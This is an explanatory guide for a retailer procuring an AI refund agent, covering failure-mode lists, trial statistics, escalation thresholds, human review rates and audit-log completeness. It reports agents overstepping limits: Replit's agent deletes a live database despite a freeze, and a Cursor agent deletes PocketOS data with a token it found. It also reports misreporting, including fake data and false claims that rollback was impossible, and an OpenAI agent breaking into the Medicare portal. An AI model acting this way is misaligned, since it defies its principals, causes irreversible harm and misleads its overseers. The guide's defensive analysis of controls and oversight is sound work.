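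Microsoft added seven failure modes to its taxonomy in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of attacks on working systems had confirmed some of the original predictions and refuted others. In one of the new modes, an agent claims permissions it does not have, and a second agent does not check. In another, material that enters a conversation early slants later decisions, though no single step looks wrong. Attackers most consistently exploited the human approval step, partly because people tire of approving requests. Microsoft gives no rates, but the finding is a good reason to ask a vendor how it tested any control that consists of a person clicking "approve".

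### The table a buyer should ask for

Microsoft advises developers to ask, for each failure mode, whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and what would detect or prevent it. The retailer can require the vendor to do this for both lists, writing an entry for each failure that applies and a sentence explaining why each of the others doesn't. The entries need seven columns. The three example rows below use invented figures. The second and third are modelled on test cases in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which includes tasks from a shop's support desk.

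| Failure mode | Trigger | Effect | How it is detected | Measured rate and trials | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a refund twice | Payment system sends the money but times out before confirming | Customer receives double the amount | Daily match of payments against orders | 6 in 200 simulated time-outs without the control, 0 in 200 with it | Payment system accepts only one refund per item | Staff refund the same item by another route |
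| Agent says Finance has the case when nobody sent it | Customer asks for more than the agent may pay | Customer waits for a decision that nobody is making | Comparison of the agent's messages with Finance's queue | 2 in 100 requests above the limit, with the control | Software releases the message only when the case is in the queue | Agent implies the same thing in other words |
| Agent accepts a false approval | Customer writes in the ticket that staff agreed to a refund | Agent pays a refund that the policy forbids | Staff compare a sample of payments with the approvals register | 0 in 60 tickets with a false claim, with the control | Payment tool takes approvals only from the register | Staff member approves a refund wrongly |

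*Illustrative entries for the retailer's refund agent.*

Each entry in a list of failures has to describe the trigger specifically enough for someone to reproduce it. In a case from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer returning two orders wanted each refund paid to the other order's card, but would accept the original cards if the shop's rules required it. The agent went ahead with the first choice, which the rules forbade, and told the customer that the return had gone through. The entry for this failure should include "customer states a preference and a fallback," because "agent misapplies refund policy" is too vague for a tester to reproduce.

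Detection deserves more attention than vendors are likely to give it, because some errors leave the result looking correct. *trajectory-judge* (2026) simulated a refund desk and planted six kinds of error. An agent that skipped a required check still produced the right outcome when the customer was due the full price, and a wrong one only when a restocking fee applied. An unsupported statement to the customer never changed the outcome. These results were built into the simulation, so they show what can happen, not how often it does. A vendor that checks only whether the right sum reached the right card would miss the unsupported statement and, when the full price was due, the skipped check.

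The best controls are outside the model. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a customer who bought a $989.70 tablet with a gift card and wanted the refund on a Mastercard, which the shop's policy did not allow. The agent agreed, but a software gate between the agent and the payment system blocked the refund. The agent had already told the customer to expect the money on the Mastercard, and that false promise belongs in the column for remaining risk. A written instruction to the agent is a weaker control. Replit's programming agent deleted a customer's live database despite one.

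A retailer's list of agent failures should include paying customers too little, although retailers will naturally concentrate on paying too much. In *StoreBench* (2026), a simulation in which agents run an online shop, some agents offered less than the full refund, the customers refused it, and the shop was fined, leaving it worse off than if it had paid in full. The list should also include failures specific to agents with a memory. For example, an agent in *MemEvoBench* (2026) remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for theirs.

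### How many trials a rate needs

Suppose the vendor reports that its agent handled 60 refund requests without a mistake. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

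For 60 trials the limit is about 5% (4.9% without the approximation). The retailer handles 2,000 requests a month, so the vendor's perfect record is compatible with about 100 wrong decisions a month. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but 60 trials are too few to show that. If the retailer tries the agent on 200 old requests and finds no errors, the limit falls to 1.5%, or 30 wrong decisions a month. Lowering it to two a month would take 3,000 trials without an error. The rule works only when there are no failures. A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to nearly 8%.

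The percentage applies only to cases like the ones tested. All 60 trials in the third row of the table were tickets with a false claim of approval, so the 5% is a share of such tickets. If the retailer receives 40 of them a month, the limit is two wrong payments, not 100. A vendor may make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of testing 60 simple requests and presenting the result as if it covered angry customers, gifts and orders split between two cards.

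Repeating the same test is worth doing, but it doesn't count as a new trial either. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 75.2% on all three. A vendor that runs each request once may therefore record a success that the agent cannot repeat. But if it runs 20 requests three times each, the safer value of *n* for new requests is 20, and the limit is about 14%. The buyer should ask for both numbers. The rates also remain the vendor's own claims until someone independent has checked them.

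### Failures that are not on the list

No list of failures can be complete, and one objection to using a list is that a buyer may stop looking for failures it omits. Cemri and colleagues say that their list does not cover every possible failure, and the studies of 2026 confirmed this within months. Microsoft calls its own list a "living document" and warns against using it as a compliance checklist.

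Even an incomplete list of failures helps the retailer choose safeguards. It also shows whether the vendor has looked for failures at all, which is hard to fake when every row needs a trigger and a number of trials. It gives both companies the same terms for what happened, so they spend less time arguing when something goes wrong. The danger is that the retailer treats the listed failures as the only ones, and the best protection is a control that works whatever the cause. A daily cap on the agent's total refunds limits the loss from a failure nobody has thought of, and so does a weekly check of randomly chosen cases.

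The list also needs a rule for adding new failures. Li and colleagues set aside every GitHub failure that did not fit an existing type, and added a type only when several records showed the same mechanism. That rule is sensible for research but too slow for a retailer, which should want a new row after one serious incident or one near miss in the trial. The retailer should also want the vendor to add failures that other customers report. Microsoft took 14 months to update its list, but the retailer could reasonably ask for a revision every quarter and after any change of model or payment tool.

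To add a row, the vendor has to work out what caused the failure, and that requires good records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of three multi-agent systems, access to the full execution record significantly improved how well the causes of failures were identified. Li and colleagues also rechecked their earlier records every time they changed the list, which is worth copying. A complaint that the retailer's staff blamed on a confused customer in March may turn out to be an example of the double-payment failure that the vendor first described in June.

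## When an agent must stop and ask: the Replit database deletion

A buyer learns from a failure list what an agent can get wrong. The escalation threshold, the point at which the agent must stop and ask, determines which of those mistakes a person has a chance to prevent, but only if the agent stops. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose service builds and hosts software from plain-English requests, deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing.

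### What happened in July 2025

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the episode through his posts. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and then he found that it had deleted his database.

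Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. SFist (2025) reported from screenshots he posted that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Tom's Hardware quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted everything "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent wrote that it had violated his instructions.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback and reported on 19 July that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation, so it could not direct users to it. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds of Lemkin posting that nobody could enforce one.

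He also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". In The Register's report, the remark follows his complaint about 4,000 records of fictional people, so he may have meant the invented data rather than the deletion.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, although Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The screenshots are poor evidence of the cause. In one, the agent said it had "panicked", but an agent's account of its own conduct is unreliable, and this agent was also wrong about the rollback.

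### What Replit changed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that NDTV reproduced. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said that customers could already restore a backup with one click. He also announced two changes to the product.

One change was to separate the development database, where the agent works, from the production database, which holds live data. According to HackerNoon, a Replit app had used a single database for both. Replit separated them the following Monday. In new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the agent's changes stay in the development database until the developer moves them to production. The other change was a chat-only mode for planning, in which the agent could discuss the project without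 altering it.

Both changes help even if the agent follows instructions no better than before. With separate databases, a mistake in development doesn't affect live data. In a chat-only mode, the agent can't delete anything. In September 2026, Replit also limited the damage from mistakes that still get through by adding scheduled backups, which create one restore point a day for the production database (Replit, 2026). Customers have to switch them on and could still lose up to a day's data.

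### A second deletion, in April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how an AI agent deleted the company's production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion took nine seconds. Most products in the AI Agent Index have a documented stop control, but few people could have used one in time.

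The database was on Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had told it to delete anything. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a single deletion request. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but admits that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

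On Railway's dashboard, a deletion took effect after 48 hours, and the user could undo it until then. Through the API, the interface that programs use, the same deletion took effect at once. It also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway later recovered all the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a release note of 1 May, announced that API deletions now also wait 48 hours because of the incident.

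Replit's agent made changes that the customer had forbidden. Replit also supplied the hosting and the database, so it could fix the fault itself. At PocketOS, the missing safeguard was at the hosting company, which had sold neither the agent nor the model. A retailer buying a refund agent could have the same problem. The payment company's screen might ask a clerk to confirm every refund over $500, while its API approves the agent's requests immediately. The retailer should test the limit through the API and give the agent a token that can only refund orders.

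### An instruction is not a limit

An instruction to ask first is part of the model's input, so it makes asking more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A limit is a rule in the software or permissions through which the agent acts, and it holds whatever the model produces. Lemkin had given an instruction but wanted a limit, and he concluded that Replit had no way to enforce one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the same distinction from another case. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Refusing an agent's request may not stop it either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route,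 and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

Some limits are weaker than they look. Yan built a software gate that uses a model to sort an agent's tools into categories, such as spending and deleting, so that a user's rules can apply to them. When Yan simulated a rule that banned a category, the gate missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Five of ten tools chosen for being hard to classify got different labels on repeated runs. Yan concludes that the gate is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

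A limit on refund amounts can be much simpler to enforce than a rule about customers who mention an injury, because the payment software only has to compare two numbers. Detecting a mention of an injury requires something that interprets language, and it will sometimes miss one. A buyer should therefore ask what each threshold is and what enforces it.

### What an escalation specification must state

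In the escalation specification, the vendor and the buyer write down when the agent stops and what happens next. It must state what triggers a stop, who receives the case, how long that person has to answer, what the agent does meanwhile, and who may change any of this. The entries below are illustrative.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: value | Refunds on one order come to more than $250 | Payment software |
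| Trigger: irreversibility | Refund by bank transfer, which the retailer cannot recall | Payment software |
| Trigger: low confidence | No order matches, two orders match, or a tool call fails three times | A counter in the vendor's software |
| Trigger: out-of-scope request | Customer asks for compensation or mentions an injury | A model that screens messages and may miss some |
| Who receives the case | Refunds desk, or the duty manager when the desk is closed | Case queue |
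| Response time | Four working hours, then the case goes to the duty manager; silence never counts as approval | Case queue |
| While waiting | Agent pays nothing on the order and gives the customer the deadline | Payment software blocks the order; an instruction covers the message |
| Changes to settings | Head of finance only, with a dated record of each change | Access rights, which neither the agent nor the refunds desk has |

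The value trigger adds up all refunds on an order because an agent that can't pay $400 at once might pay $200 twice. The trigger also needs to work alongside a list of forbidden actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule permits, and sends the rest to a person. It also sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The retailer could forbid payment to a new card, allow small refunds to the original card, and have a person decide everything else, which matters most for requests nobody foresaw.

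Low confidence is the hardest trigger to write. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops on its own. It stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in only 11%. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Triggers based on events that software can count are easier to check. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, if it cannot make progress, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

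The person who receives the case needs more options than approving or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two arrangements in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, a person confirms the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands back control, and the person can change the details or add information before anything happens. A refund clerk will often want the second, for example to deduct a restocking fee from a $300 refund. Under EU law, the people who oversee a high-risk system should likewise have the authority to intervene.

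People who answer permission prompts all day have a strong motive to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. That is a reason not to let the refunds desk change the settings.

### Where to set the refund threshold

The $250 in the table comes from a short calculation with invented inputs. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a review costs $4 of staff time, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. Suppose also that a wrong refund loses the whole amount. For a refund of value *v*, the expected loss without review is 0.02 × *v*, and review prevents 80% of it, or 0.016 × *v*. Review pays for itself when 0.016 × *v* is more than $4:

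*v* > 4 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $250

If 200 refunds a month are above that line, reviewing them costs 200 × $4 = $800. The agent gets about four of them wrong, and reviewers catch 3.2 of those on average. If the average refund is $400, the review prevents 3.2 × $400 = $1,280 in losses and leaves the retailer $480 better off. The errors that reviewers miss still cost it $320 a month.

The threshold changes with each input. If the retailer can recover half of the money it pays out wrongly, a mistake costs half as much and the threshold doubles to $500. If instead the error rate is 5%, the threshold falls to $100. Because 60 clean trials cannot rule out a rate of nearly 5%, a retailer that has run only a short trial has reason to start with a low limit and raise it later. The calculation also leaves out refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. These never reach a reviewer because there is no payment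 to review, so the retailer needs a separate trigger or a sample to catch them.

### How well people review

The 80% is the least certain number in the calculation. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

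Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a clerk who answers for the refund budget should do better. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened within a single group of people doing the same job, and neither objection explains that drop.

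Yan's study gives a higher figure. It put 113 people from outside the software industry in charge of a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those unrequested actions. Twelve of the 34 people in that group approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

Another group in the same study wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points less. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions those rules referred to them. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People in every group reported a strong sense of control, so staff may feel in control of an agent when they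 are not.

The table applies these catch rates to the retailer's calculation, keeping the 2% error rate, the $4 review and the 200 cases averaging $400. Nobody measured these rates on refunds, so the results show how much the assumed catch rate matters and do not forecast what a refunds desk would achieve.

| Share of errors caught | Source of the figure | Break-even refund | Monthly loss avoided | Net of $800 review cost |
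|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumption | $250 | $1,280 | $480 gain |
| 59.6% | Yan, approval of every action | $336 | $954 | $154 gain |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | $1,471 | $218 | $582 loss |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | $4,000 | $80 | $720 loss |

With these refunds, reviewers have to catch half the errors for the retailer to break even. If they catch too few, the retailer can raise the threshold, which may also improve the catch rate, since people who see fewer cases may read them more carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a budget. Its example, which is illustrative rather than measured, contrasts a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, whose reviewer is clicking "approve" by reflex long before the dangerous request arrives. The retailer's 200 cases a month come to nine or ten a working day,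 which one clerk could read properly. If the agent escalated half of its 2,000 requests, the clerk would face nearly 50 a day.

Review fails partly because of what reviewers are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. The refunds desk should see the item, the amount, the policy rule the agent relied on and whether anyone can recover the money. It should get one request per case, not one per tool call. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its single actions. Part of that gap exists because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but the gap also suggests that people pay attention when they have something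 to judge.

### Watching instead of approving

Some evidence suggests that approving each action is the wrong form of supervision. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks these users had moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and advises against requiring a person to approve every action.

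That reading is plausible for programmers, who can test the agent's code and undo it before release. It fits refunds less well, because an interruption comes too late once the payment has gone. Also, not all of the 17% of interruptions that users made because the agent was slow or doing too much show careful oversight. A retailer can still use this approach for small refunds if a clerk checks the previous day's payments and stops the agent when a pattern looks wrong. Above the threshold, the agent needs approval first, or a delay like Railway's 48 hours, during which somebody can cancel the payment.

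Software can do part of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The company does not say how many safe commands the check blocked, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An automatic check would cost very little per refund, so the retailer could run it on all 2,000. But a checker that reads the same order database as the agent would also approve sending the gift refund to the giver.

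The retailer can measure its own catch rate before relying on one. During the trial, with payments switched off, it can add refunds it knows to be wrong to the clerks' queue, much as Anthropic swapped in its dangerous command. If the clerks catch 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 67% to 89%, which puts the threshold somewhere between $225 and $300. The retailer should also record how long each review takes. At $30 an hour, a $4 review takes eight minutes, whereas the people who approved every action in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each. Their decisions were simpler than a disputed refund, but a clerk who spends eight seconds on a refund is not doing the eight-minute review that the calculation assumes. The retailer should repeat the test after a few months of live use, when clerks have seen hundreds of correct refunds and very few wrong ones.

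## Missing log entries and late notice: Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Medicare portal

If clerks review 200 of the retailer's 2,000 refund requests a month, nobody looks at the other 1,800 unless something goes wrong. The retailer then depends on the audit log, which can be missing entries and still look complete. In 2025, some Microsoft customers had incomplete logs and did not know it.

### The gap in Copilot's log

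Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers questions by reading files the user has permission to open. The customer's audit log is supposed to show which files it read. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on those entries when he noticed that some were missing. His article for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, describes how Copilot could use a file's contents without the log recording the access.

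Korman reported the gap on 4 July. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an independent check published five days later, found that Copilot's log entries now included the files.

Korman says Microsoft confirmed on a call on 14 August that it did not plan to tell its customers about the flaw. It had also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because it would apply the fix itself and customers had nothing to install. When Korman objected, Microsoft added that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) contrasts this with Microsoft's promise a year earlier to issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers need not act. Korman accepts that the decision was consistent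 with the policy, since the flaw was not rated critical, but thinks the policy is wrong.

Korman has a good point. Customers had nothing to install, but they did have reason to recheck conclusions they had drawn from the log, because a log with gaps cannot prove that nobody opened a file. That would matter to a hospital that uses the log to meet privacy rules, or a company that submitted it in a lawsuit. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries, though, and Korman's claim that any Copilot customer's log is "probably wrong" is based on how easily he came across the problem. His company also sells security products.

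Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had already described the gap at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. Customers would have struggled to find it because Microsoft supplied the assistant, the file store and the log. When Copilot opens a file, the log records a Copilot interaction, not an ordinary file access, so customers had no second entry to compare it with.

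### A fix that did not last

Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers at the monitoring company Datadog created an agent, changed its settings and compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it records. After 24 hours, four kinds of event were still missing, including changes to who could log in to the agent and whether it recorded conversations.

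Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025, and all four kinds of event were appearing when it tested again in October. In November two of them were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but on 2 March 2026 it said its engineers could not reproduce the fault, which Datadog was still seeing. Datadog sells tools that read these logs, but others can easily repeat its tests, and its dated timeline includes Microsoft's replies. Because the gaps came back, the retailer can repeat any test of the log after an update, including one meant to repair the log.

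### What a complete record holds

Suppose a customer called Ms Okafor receives two refunds of $40 for one kettle. To find out why, the retailer needs a record of each step the agent took. The table lists the fields in that record, with invented entries for the first refund. Most of the fields come from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) and the sample log in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

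| Field | Entry for the first payment | What the retailer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case number | 14:02:07, case 4471 | Which steps belong together, and their order |
| User and agent | Ms Okafor's request, handled by the payment agent | Who asked and which agent acted |
| Permission used | Access token for refunds to the original card | Whether the agent had authority |
| Instruction and inputs | Her email, the order, the returns rule | What information the agent had |
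| Tool call and result | $40 refund requested, no reply in 30 seconds | What the agent did and what came back |
| Checks and approvals | Below the $250 limit, no approval needed | Whether the controls worked |
| Versions | Model, written instructions and payment tool | Whether this was the product the retailer tested |
| Link to other agents | Step 3, by the policy agent, led to this step | Where a mistake began |

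The next entry, at 14:02:38, records the same request with the reply "paid". Together with the two refunds on Ms Okafor's card, the entries point to the time-out failure on the vendor's list. If the log left out the results, the retailer would see two payments and could blame the agent, a clerk or the payment company.

The version field in a log is easy to forget. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards body CEN, defines traceability as being able to check from the logs that a system matched the version placed on the market. A retailer that tested a model in March and has a dispute in June needs to know whether the vendor changed the model in between.

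A log should also include what the agent tried and failed to do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists rejected requests, permission checks, credential use and changes to the agent's memory. At PocketOS, a credential-use entry would have shown that the agent used a token nobody had given it for the job. CEN's draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. In the refund product, that would cover a case the agent promised to send to Finance but never sent.

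*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also asks developers to log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can give an investigator useful leads, but the Replit agent's wrong claim about the rollback suggests that tool calls and their results are better evidence. Where several agents work together, the document makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent. For the refund product that is usually the vendor, and the contract should name the vendor as responsible.

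### Protecting the log from changes

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious add-on could overwrite, so an attacker who takes control of the agent could erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has identified this as a gap and called for logs that agents cannot alter.

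One remedy is a hash chain, in which the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each entry and stores it in the next one. If someone later changes the amount in entry 50, anyone who checks the chain can see that its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 50 onwards, or delete the most recent entries. The vendor should therefore send the latest hash to the retailer every day. If the vendor then rewrites an old entry, the recomputed chain will not match the hash that the retailer already holds.

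Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) recommends signing each log entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold. The author, who is building a product that does this, goes too far in arguing that a log which someone could silently alter has no value as evidence. An ordinary log that matches the payment company's statement is still good evidence that the payment happened, though it is weaker evidence about steps that nobody else recorded, such as which rule the agent applied.

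A hash chain also cannot detect entries that the software never wrote. Copilot's log could have passed every check for alteration with the file names missing. CEN's draft defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness, so a buyer who asks only whether the log is "tamper-proof" has not asked whether it is complete.

### Keeping, exporting and limiting the log

The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, which include AI for credit scoring and recruitment. A refund agent would not ordinarily count as high-risk, so the contract has to specify how long to keep the agent's logs.

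Six months of logs is too little to investigate a problem discovered late. The Copilot gap lasted at least a year. When OpenAI found in 2026 that its agents had broken into outside systems, it reviewed their activity back to November 2025. In October 2026, a company with only six months of logs could have looked back only to April. If a harm is irreversible, CEN's draft would make providers keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. The retailer could ask for 13 months, which covers a full year of seasonal sales, and longer if customers can still dispute a refund after that.

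The retailer also has to be able to export the log and read it. Office 365 for IT Pros found details of Copilot's activity in the audit log, in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox and through a programming interface. Part of one compliance record needed decoding before anyone could read it. During the trial, the retailer should export a day's log, open it without the vendor's software and follow one refund from start to finish. The contract should allow the same export at any time, including after the contract ends.

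A fuller log also carries more privacy and legal risk. Customers write to a refunds desk about injuries, illness and money. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately leaves the text of prompts and answers out of its main audit log, because administrators could otherwise read private material and an attacker with an administrator's account could collect it. Office 365 for IT Pros passes on a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows which files Copilot opened, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files.

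If the retailer kept no message text, some disputes would be impossible to settle because it could not see what the customer had asked for. It can instead store the messages separately from the log. The log holds times, amounts, permissions, results and a reference number for each message, and a clerk investigating a payment can read it. Only a few named people can open the messages, which have card numbers removed and are deleted sooner than the log.

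### Logging standards in 2026

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not say which fields a log must contain. Help Net Security found no finished technical standard in April 2026. The duties will also start later than first planned, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

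Two logging standards are on the way. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is international. The version that went out for comment in Europe, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), covers which events should trigger a log entry, which information is required or only recommended, and who may have access. The second, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links logging to the AI Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now refers to a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970, although the European version is still a final draft. CEN's listings give publication dates in May and June 2027.

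So a vendor that claims in 2026 to comply with "the EU logging standard" is at best following a draft. The retailer can attach its own table of fields to the contract and require the vendor to meet the European standards within, say, six months of publication. It should also keep the right to add events later because, according to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. The draft also warns that logging costs money and can slow the system down, so a retailer that asks for everything on the first day may pay for many records that nobody reads.

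### Testing the log for completeness

The retailer can find missing entries by repeating Datadog's test with more actions and a second set of records. During the trial, it has the agent carry out 300 known actions, such as looking up an order, sending a refund in the payment company's test system or emailing a test customer. It waits a day for late entries, then compares the agent's log, line by line, with the records of the order database, the payment system and the mail server.

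The retailer should check the log against the payment company's records, and the records against the log. A payment in the records that is absent from the log is a missing entry. A payment in the log that the payment company never received is just as serious, because the agent may have told a customer that the money was on its way. When a payment appears in both, the times and amounts should match.

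If none of the 300 actions is missing from the log, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of actions that go unlogged. With 2,000 requests a month and three tool calls each, the agent takes 6,000 actions, so 1% would be 60 missing entries a month. One missing entry in the test raises the limit to about 1.6%, but the cause matters more. The vendor should find and fix it, and then the retailer should restart the 300-action test.

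The choice of actions matters as much as the number. The Copilot gap appeared only in some circumstances, and a test of ordinary requests can miss such a fault. If a gap affects one action in 200, the chance that 300 randomly chosen actions all miss it is 0.995^300, or about 22%. The retailer should therefore include refusals, time-outs, second attempts, approvals, steps taken by a second agent and changes to the agent's settings. If it spreads the 300 evenly over ten kinds of action, each kind gets 30, and finding no missing entries for one kind only limits its gap rate to about 10%. The kinds that move money or open customer records should get more than an equal share.

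It is harder to check which orders an agent has read than which refunds it has issued. The payment company records each refund, but there may be no record that the agent opened a customer's order unless the order database logs who opened what. The retailer should turn on that logging before the test. If the vendor supplies both the agent and the database, as Microsoft supplied both Copilot and the file store, the retailer needs an access record that works separately from the agent's log. Without one, it cannot run this part of the test.

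After signing, the retailer can match every payment each day against the statement the payment company already sends. The retailer can repeat the 300-action test each quarter and after any change of model, tool or logging software.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

A good log helps only if somebody reads it and tells the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it from its own records almost two months later and took another four weeks to tell the government.

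The Australian government was affected by the agent, but nothing in the published accounts shows that it had bought it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which follows documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare portal run by Services Australia and retrieved non-public data there. In its notice, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

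| Event | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |

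The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which is probably the same night in American time.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company's response "was not good enough" and it should have informed those affected much sooner. It had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. "It is better to inform even with partial information," he told the committee. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates, and that it would support a legal duty to report such breaches. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents did things their users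 had not intended.

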